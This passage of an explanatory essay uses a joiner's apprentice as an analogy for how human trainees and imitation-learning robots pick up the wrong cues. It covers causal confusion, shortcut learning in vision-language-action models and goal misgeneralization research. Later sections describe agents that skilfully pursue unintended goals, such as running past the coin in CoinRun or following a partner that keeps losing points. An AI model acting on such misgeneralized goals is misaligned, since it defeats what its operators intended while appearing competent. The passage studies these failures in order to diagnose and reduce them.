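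Machles does not recommend breaking the rule, and one miner's luck doesn't establish that his method is safe. But the apprentice's question shows how badly copying could go wrong. A learner would easily notice the miner's bare face but could miss the wetting, which happens before the drilling starts. Someone who copied only the bare face would have neither the official protection nor the miner's substitute for it.

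Unwritten rules also protect people. The best carpenters on Rooke and Clark's site, whom the project manager called "tricky men", worked very fast for about three hours in an exposed position at the edge of the building, then spent the afternoon on easier jobs. No official rule told them to control their fatigue this way. They also defended a loading platform they had built without a formal design, after engineers questioned whether it was stable. Rooke and Clark do not judge who was right, but they report that the carpenters' standing on the site made it hard for the safety planner to get changes made, so an apprentice there would have learned to trust the carpenters over the planner.

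### Do Swedish trainees learn to work more safely?

Apprentices may be more likely to copy a bad example when they are not in a position to object. *Apprentice or Student?* (Grytnes, Grill and colleagues, 2017) compared training in Denmark and Sweden. The rate of fatal injuries in construction was about 40% higher in Denmark. When workers from both countries built the bridge and tunnel linking the two countries, the Danes' injury rate was three to four times the Swedes' for the same type of work.

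The researchers surveyed students at three Danish and four Swedish vocational schools and analysed the answers of the 960 who had already trained in a company. They also interviewed 30 students and 15 teachers.

| | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's position in the company | Employee on a wage | Student with a state allowance |
| Share of training spent in the company | 60–80% | 15–60% |
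| Responsible for safety there | The company | The company and the school |
| Average age of students with company training | 22.8 | 18.8 |
| Teachers' commitment to safety, as students rated it (1–6) | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Supervisors' commitment to safety, as students rated it (1–6) | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| How far company practice differed from school (1–7) | 4.38 | 3.74 |

Teachers in the two countries scored about the same, and the differences were in the companies. In the interviews, a Swedish student said he refused to fetch things from a roof without proper scaffolding, so his colleagues had to do it. A Swedish teacher told students to phone if they felt under pressure, and promised to come straight away. Swedish schools can also remove a student from a company and refuse to send any more students there.

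A Danish student coughing from insulation and plasterboard dust asked several times for a mask. He said his colleagues "got tired of me", and he thought others would put up with the dust to keep their apprenticeships. Danish students also said that being a "total rule freak" would lose them influence. Their teachers could do little and referred them to the union or the employer. The tricky men made cutting jokes about people they disapproved of, and constant remarks that one man wasn't "pulling his weight" seem to be part of why he left. None of these researchers counted how often people punished one another, but the punishments they describe fall mostly on workers who seem slow or fussy.

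It's plausible that trainees who can object without risking their jobs learn to work more safely, but the comparison can't show that training causes the difference in deaths. The fatality rate covers everyone in the industry, including people who trained decades ago. Grytnes and colleagues surveyed students about what they thought of their teachers and supervisors, but didn't measure the students' injury rates.

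Danish building companies may also be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to training, such as tighter schedules. More people would then die, and Danish students would truthfully report that their supervisors care less about safety. Swedish schools choose which companies to use, so Swedish students may be describing firms that are safer than average. With only two countries, any other difference between them could explain the death rates just as well. The bridge makes differences in the type of work a less likely explanation, but the workers who built it still differed in education, experience and attitudes.

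Age is a weaker objection. The Danes were about four years older, but the survey answers didn't vary with age, and older trainees would probably be more willing to speak up. A better test would compare injury counts for trainees who are employees and trainees who are students, in similar companies within one country. The Danish–Swedish study plausibly explains why an apprentice might keep quiet about a missing mask, but it doesn't show how many injuries that silence causes.

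### What the injury figures show

New workers get hurt more often. *What research can do*, from the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, reports that Ontario workers in their first month in a job were three times as likely as those with more than a year's experience to have an injury that kept them off work. The finding comes from a 2013 paper by Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith that covers ten years. Their earlier study of claims from 2000 found that first-month workers made four times as many claims.

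The Institute for Work & Health's *“Newness” and the risk of occupational injury* describes how Breslin and Smith made the earlier comparison. They used compensation claims for lost working time and estimated the number of workers from a national labour survey. They allowed for age, gender, broad sector and whether the job was manual, so the youth of new workers doesn't fully explain their higher risk. They counted only workers making a first claim, in case an old injury had made a new one more likely. If the survey couldn't exclude people with earlier claims, this restriction would make experienced workers look safer than they were, because more of them would have claimed before.

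Inexperience is an obvious explanation, but differences between workplaces could produce the same pattern. The paper *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* notes that people widely regard high staff turnover as a sign of a hazardous workplace. Such a workplace always has many new people in it. Suppose that dangerous jobs carry ten times the risk of safe ones, and that experience makes no difference in either. If dangerous jobs employ half of all first-month workers but only a tenth of those who have stayed more than a year, the ratio of their average risks is

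$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{5.5}{1.9} \approx 2.9.$$

That is almost as large as the threefold gap in Ontario, even though nobody in the example has learned anything. The example's numbers are extreme, and Breslin and Smith compared broadly similar jobs, so turnover is more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it. But two jobs classed as "manual work in a goods-producing industry" could still be as different as roofing and packing biscuits.

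Employers may also give newcomers the worst tasks, and people who get hurt early may leave, so that those who remain are more careful or luckier. A newcomer may also have years of experience in the trade, so *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013), an Italian study, took past experience into account. Only one in five newcomers receives any safety training, according to an estimate from the Toronto institute cited in Safety+Health's *New workers, higher risk*.

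The review *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* cites a finding from technical institutes in Bhutan that 67% of all accidents happened to people with less than a month's experience. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of risk without knowing what share of people at the institutes were that new. If two-thirds were, their risk was no higher than anyone else's.

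The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system’s message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) found that workers have a higher risk of sudden injuries in their first year, but the evidence on muscle and joint disorders was inconclusive. An apprentice who learns the wrong rule about lifting or dust may not suffer for years. Injury figures from the first month would miss most of that harm, so they can't show how much apprentices hurt themselves by copying a bad example.

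### The apprentice's second day

The apprentice who has seen the joiner change one blade now has many more things to learn from. The table gives invented examples of what he might find out about two of her habits in the following weeks.

| Source | The plug and the hook | The broom |
|---|---|---|
| The first showing | She unplugs the saw and hangs up the plug | She sweeps |
| Other people doing the job | One lays the plug on the saw table | They all sweep |
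| The order in which he gets tasks | He can't touch the saw for a month | He sweeps on his first day |
| Comments on his own attempts | Someone shouts when he reaches for the nut too early, but nobody minds where he puts the plug | Someone thanks him for sweeping |
| Jokes and complaints | A colleague teases him for checking the plug twice | People grumble when he stops to fetch the vacuum cleaner |
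| Stories | Someone lost a fingertip to a saw that was still plugged in | Nobody has one, because asthma takes years to develop |
| Asking the joiner | "It's there so I can see it" | "We've always swept" |
| School and official guidance | Unplug the saw and keep control of the plug | Never sweep up wood dust |

The apprentice's sources mostly agree about the plug, and by combining them he learns what one demonstration couldn't teach him: he must unplug the saw, and he can put the plug anywhere he can see it. Everything he learns inside the workshop supports sweeping with the broom, and he learns that he should stop only from school and the official guidance. His colleagues were right about the saw, so he has good reason to trust them about the dust. After a year there, he may be less likely to use the vacuum cleaner than he was on his first day.

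## Why does a robot copy the wrong cue?

A robot that clones recordings learns only from them. Unlike the apprentice, it hears no stories, and nobody shouts when it reaches for the nut too early. Its training favours anything that predicts the joiner's next action, even something she paid no attention to. In every recording from her bench, she starts on the nut just after a plug goes on the hook, so a cloned policy could learn to start on the nut whenever it sees a plug there. If a colleague then hangs up the plug of a sander, the robot will put its gripper on the blade of a saw that is still plugged in.

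*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave this kind of error its name. In its hypothetical example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, and an identical network learns from the same video with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the second network drives well, but the first brakes only when the light is on, which happens only if the car is already braking.

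Training would favour the light because it can predict braking more accurately than the pedestrians can. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong for two pictures out of 600, one when she first presses the pedal and the light is still off, and one when she lets go and the light is still on. That makes it right 99.7% of the time, compared with 99% for a rule based on pedestrians that misjudges one picture in a hundred.

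Engineers usually look for such errors by testing the policy on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings they kept out of training. That doesn't work here because the driver is also operating the pedal in those recordings, so the light still comes on when she brakes and the rule still scores 99.7%. Once the robot is driving, its own actions control the light. The light is off at first, so the robot doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

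The mathematics of causation has a notation for the difference between seeing the light on and switching it on:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = \tfrac{29}{30} \approx 0.97, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = \tfrac{30}{600} = 0.05.$$

The first probability is how often the driver brakes in pictures that show the light on. The second is how often she would brake if somebody switched the light on at random moments, which is no more often than usual. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets the second kind of probability right must have found the true causes of the expert's actions.

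### More information, worse driving

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. The five simulated tasks were getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the action to the list of measurements and gave the comparison policies random noise in its place. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

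All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the policies without the extra information approached the expert's performance. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert better but played worse.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) gave a more realistic example in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a view of the road ahead and an overhead sketch of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which in some versions also showed the path the car had just taken. The game's driver intervened if the car got stuck.

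| Overhead sketch | Shows recent path | Perplexity on held-out driving | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a negative log-likelihood, which would mean the policy in the first pair of rows typically gave the expert's actual choice a probability of about 43% with the recent path, up from about 37% without it. Yet with the recent path, the car went about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

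De Haan and colleagues reprint the first pair of rows as strong evidence of causal confusion. Collision rates varied widely between runs, but the north-up sketch produced the same pattern. Better prediction combined with worse driving is the sign of a misleading cue. Adding a road map also made the driving somewhat worse but didn't improve prediction, so the map may just have been a distraction. Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's steering every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes, but those examples didn't prevent the problem.

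### Searching for the real causes

If the robot's input consists of $n$ separate facts, and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover all of them:

$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\ G).$$

Here $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, and $\odot$ blanks out every fact marked with a zero. Training draws a new $G$ at random each time, so the network learns to predict the expert's actions as well as it can from the remaining facts. An engineer can then choose any $G$ and get a policy that uses only the facts marked with a one.

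The recordings can't show which $G$ is right, since a policy that uses the brake light does very well on them. The robot therefore tries out different policies and records how well each one does. Here are some invented scores for the car:

| Facts the policy can use | Score in a trial |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Brake light | 0 |
| Pedestrians | 10 |
| Both | 2 |

Policies that can see pedestrians score 6 on average and the others score 0, a gain of 6 points. Policies that can see the light average 1 and the others average 5, a loss of 4. The algorithm therefore keeps the pedestrians and drops the light. It estimates these differences by linear regression, with one weight for each fact, and tries promising sets of facts more often as it goes. Pong had 30 facts, which form more than a billion possible sets, but the algorithm had to estimate only 30 weights.

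On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes within tens of trials. On Pong and one of the other games, it did as well as a policy that had never seen the misleading symbol. Instead of running scored trials, the robot can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. This worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for a good score.

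The main alternative is DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it to stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. Over $T$ steps it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because one early mistake may leave it lost for the rest of the job. If $\epsilon$ is instead its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most

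$$u\,T\,\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a minute of driving with ten decisions a second, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u = 1$, the first limit is 360 and the second is 0.6.

DAgger is meant to reach the lower limit by training the policy on situations that the policy's own actions led to. This can correct the brake-light error even if nobody suspects the light. When the learner fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels that moment "brake", and after enough such labels the light no longer predicts the expert's label.

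DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do as well as de Haan and colleagues' method did with far fewer. But their method benefits from input already sorted into separate facts, which DAgger doesn't need. When they scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed true causes with the misleading one, its final score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Both approaches may require the robot to act on faulty policies, which is reasonable in a simulator but not when the robot is using a real saw.

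Learning from recordings alone would be safer, but de Haan and colleagues found that a standard statistical test for causes failed on MountainCar. The misleading input shared more information with the expert's action than one of the two true causes did (0.654 bits against 0.377). Once the test took the preceding moment into account, all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits and none looked like a cause. Each moment in MountainCar largely determines the next, so the present adds almost no information to a record of the past.

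Randomly varying how demonstrations start can provide the missing evidence, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. Suppose engineers put a pedestrian in a different place at the start of each recording. The pedestrian's position affects both the picture and what the driver does next, but it can't yet affect the brake light, because nobody has braked. The algorithm therefore rules out the light as a cause and hides it from the policy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method never hides a true cause, and they demonstrate it on two simple simulated systems.

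The joiner could do something similar by sometimes starting with a sander's plug already on the hook. If she still unplugs the saw before touching the nut, the recordings will show that a plug on the hook isn't her signal to begin. But this takes several demonstrations, because each has only one starting situation.

### The copycat problem

Many cases of causal confusion may come from one cue, the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every moment correctly except the one when she switches from the brake to the accelerator. If it drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

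Researchers expect a robot to copy the wrong cue when the expert's actions change slowly and the robot's input reveals the expert's previous action. Two successive camera images are often enough to reveal it, but a robot that sees only one image at a time can't tell how fast anything is moving.

The joiner's sweeping meets the first condition. If she sweeps for two minutes and the robot makes ten decisions a second, "keep sweeping" is the right choice about 1,200 times in a row, and nothing would prompt a copycat to stop.

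Wen and colleagues looked for copycats among policies cloned from two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They measured how well a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. In all six tasks, the clone was more predictable than the expert, and for a simulated humanoid the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the clone. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. Copying may not be the reason for that correlation, since a robot that has fallen over may be easy to predict whatever made it fall. But some clones of a running robot never started to move, which is hard to explain by an earlier fall.

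Wen and colleagues add a second network that is trained to predict the previous action from the features the policy uses. Training also changes those features to make the second network fail. Removing everything about the previous action would remove much of what the policy needs to choose the current one, because the two are so alike. The second network is therefore also given the correct current action, so that training removes only what the previous action adds to it. The method needs nothing beyond the recordings, and it improved performance across a variety of tasks, but it only works if engineers already know which cue to remove. They can specify the previous action in advance, but they would have to notice a cue like the hook before they could remove it.

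### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that de Haan and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem. In the experiments they considered, the learner can see everything that influenced the expert. A learner that sees the whole situation $x$ has no hidden influence to worry about, so

$$P(u \mid x) = P(u \mid do(x)),$$

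where $u$ is the expert's action. The brake light alone doesn't satisfy this equation, as 0.97 and 0.05 are very different, but the whole picture does. Once a minute, the recordings show a pedestrian in the road, the light off and the driver braking. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would learn to get that picture right too, and to do so it would have to watch the pedestrian.

On this account, the cloned policy fails because it has too little data or too simple a network. Its few errors fall in situations that its own actions will make common. The rule about the light gets only two pictures in 600 wrong, but one of them shows a pedestrian ahead with the light off, and a car that fails to brake stays in that situation. Spencer and colleagues call this distribution shift driven by feedback, meaning the robot's actions change what it sees next.

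They divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy one, the network can match the expert exactly, and plenty of data is enough. In the hard one, it can't, and its mistakes lead to situations the expert never visited, so it needs an expert to label them, as in DAgger. In between is what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the network can't match the expert exactly but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. There, the robot can practise in a simulator, and the engineers can give each recorded situation the weight

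$$\frac{\rho_{\text{robot}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how often the robot and the expert visit it. A car that ignores pedestrians meets "pedestrian ahead, light off" much more often than the driver did. The picture of her first touching the brake therefore gains weight until relying on the light no longer pays.

Spencer and colleagues also reran plain cloning on seven standard simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations each. It came close to the expert on most of them, scoring 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, but did less well with a four-legged robot (3,353 against 4,186). They also report reasonable results on de Haan and colleagues' experiments after using stronger optimization and different networks. This is good evidence that some reported failures came from poor training. But Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks so easy that they don't reproduce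 the errors engineers see on real roads, so the results don't settle what goes wrong there.

Cloning would fail even with unlimited data if the expert reacted to something the learner couldn't observe. In an example from Pfrommer and colleagues, the driver hears a horn but the robot has only cameras. One way to distinguish this problem from a shortage of data is to give a flexible network many more recordings from the same expert. If the error keeps shrinking, the problem was too little data. If it levels off, the learner is probably missing something the expert could observe, or the expert never visited the situations that matter. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, more demonstrations closed the gap on some tasks but not on others.

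Another test removes the feedback. An engineer changes the cue before the robot moves, then sees which way it starts to go. If its first movement follows the cue, earlier mistakes can't be the reason. This result would count against feedback as the explanation but not against distribution shift in general, because the changed cue still differs from the training data.

When the learner can see everything the expert used, the wrong-cue and distribution-shift accounts are largely compatible. The wrong cue explains what the robot does, and distribution shift explains why the error was so small in the recordings and so large on the road. But the first account leads engineers to look for a cue to remove, while the second leads them to give more weight to rare situations.

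### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction should determine which task the robot does. But if the images in the training data also reveal the task, the model can learn to choose its actions without using the words. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a convenient but irrelevant cue.

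In April 2026, Xu, Zheng and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on a simulated coffee-making task with two objects (*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*). Each instruction identified the right object by either its position or its colour. The models had seen all the objects and positions in training, but the tests combined them with the instructions in new ways. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object, where guessing would give 50%.

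| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 did far worse than guessing on colours, so it wasn't ignoring the words. Xu and colleagues explain that "red" had gone with a downward movement in training, so the model moved down whenever the instruction included "red", wherever the red object was. Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction. These results come from one task with two objects, so they don't measure how often the models misunderstand colours in general.

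All three models complete at least about 97% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tests. A model that Xu and colleagues trained without robot pre-training also reached 97%. LIBERO's test scenes are so similar to its training scenes that a model can succeed by repeating familiar movements. Held-out recordings also resemble the training recordings, so testing on them doesn't reveal the brake-light error.

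Another of their tests resembles the example of the plug on the hook. In training, each job began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. When the researchers started with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight for the fries. They had learned to treat "one burger left" as a sign that the first step was done.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues reported a way to make robots less likely to follow the wrong cue. They trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with the angles swapped. One model, π0, attempted the task it had seen from that camera angle in 99% of trials and never completed the one it was instructed to do. A robot that carries out the wrong task well comes close to goal misgeneralization, in which a learner competently pursues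 the wrong goal.

Task scrubbing adds a classifier that is trained to identify the robot's task from the image features. Training changes the features to make the classifier fail, the classifier adapts, and the features change again. The part of the network that chooses actions can't rely on a signal that keeps changing, so it learns to use the instruction, which stays the same. The cue is still present after scrubbing, and a new classifier could use the finished model's image features to identify the task.

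The table shows results before and after scrubbing, with the cue swapped. In the physical tests, a robot had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the purple cup had always gone left and the green one right. In the harder version, a blue towel was also in the background whenever the cup was purple.

| Model and cue | Completed the instructed task | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| π0, camera angle (simulated) | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
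| π0.5, camera angle (simulated) | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour (physical) | 57.5% → 87.5% | 17.5% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and towel (physical) | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

π0.5 is the exception. Scrubbing worked in two of its three training runs, but in the third the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. Its success rate with familiar camera angles also fell from 66% to 45%. The physical results come from one training run per condition, and all the tests used only two tasks.

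Different models learned different cues from the same demonstrations. Before scrubbing, MiniVLA followed the camera angle every time. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials. The demonstrations fit both "follow the words" and "follow the camera angle", so which one a model learns depends partly on its design and earlier training. Similarly, what the apprentice already knows about workshops affects which explanation of the hook he prefers.

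Gerigk and colleagues also provide evidence on the dispute over feedback. They measured whether a model's internal features were closer to the instructed task or to the cue's task on the first image, before the robot had moved. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot went on to follow the cue. Because the preference was there before the robot acted, the robot's own mistakes can't explain it.

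In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) alter the camera view, background and image quality of existing recordings, and train the model to predict a description of the near future that stays the same under those changes. With swapped camera views, success rose from zero to 58%, and a measure of how much the model relied on the shortcut fell from 0.73 to 0.05. The model averaged 69.1% in a test with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, 11.4 percentage points better than the best alternative. But in unaltered scenes it succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for that alternative.

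Someone who shows a robot two tasks once each will easily give it a misleading cue by accident. The light will have changed between the two showings, or someone will have moved a towel, and the robot could use either difference to tell the two tasks apart perfectly. It can't learn from the recordings alone which differences matter, though the teacher might help by pointing or looking at the right object.

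### When more data doesn't remove the shortcut

More varied demonstrations would show that the towel is irrelevant. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) described a setup in which no amount of data removes the shortcut. A large model, which stays unchanged, controls a robot, and a human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. A small second network learns from these takeovers to predict corrections, which the robot then adds to the large model's actions.

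It seems sensible to tell the small network what the large model intends to do. But let $u_b$ be the large model's action, $u_h$ the operator's, and $\Delta$ the correction that the small network predicts. The right correction is $u_h - u_b$, so the small network's error is

$$\Delta - (u_h - u_b) = (u_b + \Delta) - u_h.$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that predicts the operator's whole action. The small network receives the large model's action, $u_b$, as an input, so it can cancel it exactly. If the large model proposes moving 5 cm and the operator moves 2 cm, the small network can match the operator perfectly by outputting 2 cm minus whatever the large model proposes. The robot would then move 2 cm even if the large model had proposed 50 cm. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any set of recordings, learning the correction this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from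 scratch. The small network therefore has to do the whole job itself, in exactly the situations where the large model was failing.

One solution is to give the small network only the size of the large model's planned step. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95.0% with this kind of correction, and 40.0% when the small network also received the large model's full action. Although that last version succeeded least often, its pads covered the target better on average than the large model's did. On a physical robot that had to plug connectors into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%. Adding the same two hours to the training data and retraining the large model, as one version of DAgger does, gave 20.0%.

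The theorem applies only to this setup, and it doesn't show that the resulting policy must be bad. Cloning the operator is a good solution for a network that has enough data to do it well. The proof also places no limit on the functions the small network can learn. If the large model's action depends only on images and measurements that the small network also receives, a powerful enough network could compute that action and cancel it anyway, so withholding the action probably helps by making the cancellation harder to learn. Guo and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, but its practical harm seems to come from a small network having too few examples, which is closer to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

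## When does a capable learner pursue the wrong goal?

Suppose a robot has learned to change saw blades in workshops that all have a hook beside the saw, and now works in one where the only hook is behind a cabinet. It guides the plug past a stack of timber, reaches around the cabinet and hangs the plug on the hook, out of sight. The robot has done something difficult well, but the joiner wanted the plug where she could see it.

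This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. As long as every hook is beside a saw, "hang up the plug" and "keep the plug in sight" lead to the same behaviour, so good results in training don't show which goal the robot has learned. Other failures can look similar:

| What the robot does in the new workshop | What went wrong |
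|---|---|
| Reaches for the spot where the hook used to be and drops the plug | It memorized a movement |
| Starts on the nut of a live saw because a sander's plug is on the hook | Causal confusion |
| Finds the hook behind the cabinet and hangs up the plug | Goal misgeneralization |
| Sweeps up the dust, as the joiner did | The demonstration was bad |

Causal confusion can overlap with goal misgeneralization, because the first term describes the cause of a failure and the second describes what the failure looks like. But a robot that relies on the wrong cue may just become clumsy rather than pursue the wrong goal. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot that had learned to pass a cube from one gripper to the other performed much worse after a mild change to its surroundings, but nothing suggests that it was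 trying to do something else.

To test for a wrong goal, a reader can name another goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training, then ask how well it predicts the new behaviour. It should do better than the intended goal, and better than a fixed routine with no goal at all. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the comparison with a fixed routine into symbols:

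$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\tau$ is what the learner did, $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible routine, and $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or routine was beforehand. Under this definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the learner scores badly on the intended goal and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average.

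Researchers have calculated how likely it is that a policy is pursuing a goal, using a small grid. One policy kept travelling to the square where its target had been in training, and its path was about 8 million times more probable if it was seeking a goal than if it was not. Another policy got stuck when its starting point changed, and the calculation gave it only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation is too large to do in bigger worlds, so researchers usually judge by watching how the policy behaves.

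A bad reward can also produce skilful misbehaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system exploiting a bad reward scores well on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. If nobody scored the new situation, the post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking what the people who did the scoring would have preferred. For a demonstration, the equivalent question is what the joiner would have done. She would have kept the plug in sight and swept up the dust, so the robot that hides the plug has the wrong goal, while a robot that sweeps has learned what she showed it.

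The diagnosis matters because the usual remedy, making the learner more capable, can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of which outcomes are worth having. Improving the first model makes the policy less clumsy, but if the second is wrong, better planning brings the policy closer to the wrong result. The robot that reached around the cabinet might have failed to do so if it had been clumsier.

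### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments involve agents that learned from rewards, not demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents this way on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

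When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. To test whether the agents were heading for the wall there, the researchers made a wall that an agent could pass through. All 114 times an agent reached this wall, it kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different wrong goals, so an engineer who looked only at the reward estimates would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

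In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were already carrying.

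When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more variety helped further. But small variations may not be enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the researchers varied its position within a region near the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

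These agents had a correct reward and a great deal of practice. A learner with one demonstration has neither, so it gets no low score when it misunderstands. The same mistake is at least as plausible for that learner, but these experiments don't show how often it happens.

### Following the wrong partner

The cultural transmission experiment is closer to an apprenticeship. For *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), researchers at DeepMind built a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent earned a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for each wrong one. Nobody told it the order, which changed from one world to the next. With five spheres, a random order has a one in twelve chance of being right.

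During training the agent often had a partner, a scripted character that knew the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner because doing so earned it rewards. The engineers encouraged this by training it to estimate where the partner was, and they sometimes removed the partner partway through so that the agent had to remember the route. After training, the agent could follow a human through a world it had never seen and repeat the route once the human had left. Its network's parameters no longer changed, so it learned the route from the demonstration using its memory.

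Shah, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order (*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, 2022, a summary of their paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The agent followed it and kept losing points, though it could observe the penalties. It could still move around and track a partner well, but it behaved as if its goal were to follow the partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

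If the partner goes wrong at every step, a follower that enters ten spheres scores −8 points, because the first sphere always earns a point. An agent wandering at random among five spheres would roughly break even, so the follower would have done better without the ability to learn from others.

The researchers produced this failure unintentionally, which makes it better evidence than an experiment designed to cause one. However, they were trying to produce an agent that follows others, and every partner it trained with was worth following.

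An apprentice who copies a careless master, such as the Danish metalworker who ground steel without a mask, makes a similar mistake. But an apprentice has usually met unreliable people before, and the agent hadn't. Suppose an apprentice thinks that one master in a hundred is careless, that a careful master leads him into a mistake one time in twenty, and that a careless one does so four times in five. Each mistake multiplies the odds of carelessness by 16. After three in a row, the odds are

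$$\frac{1}{99} \times 16^3 \approx 41,$$

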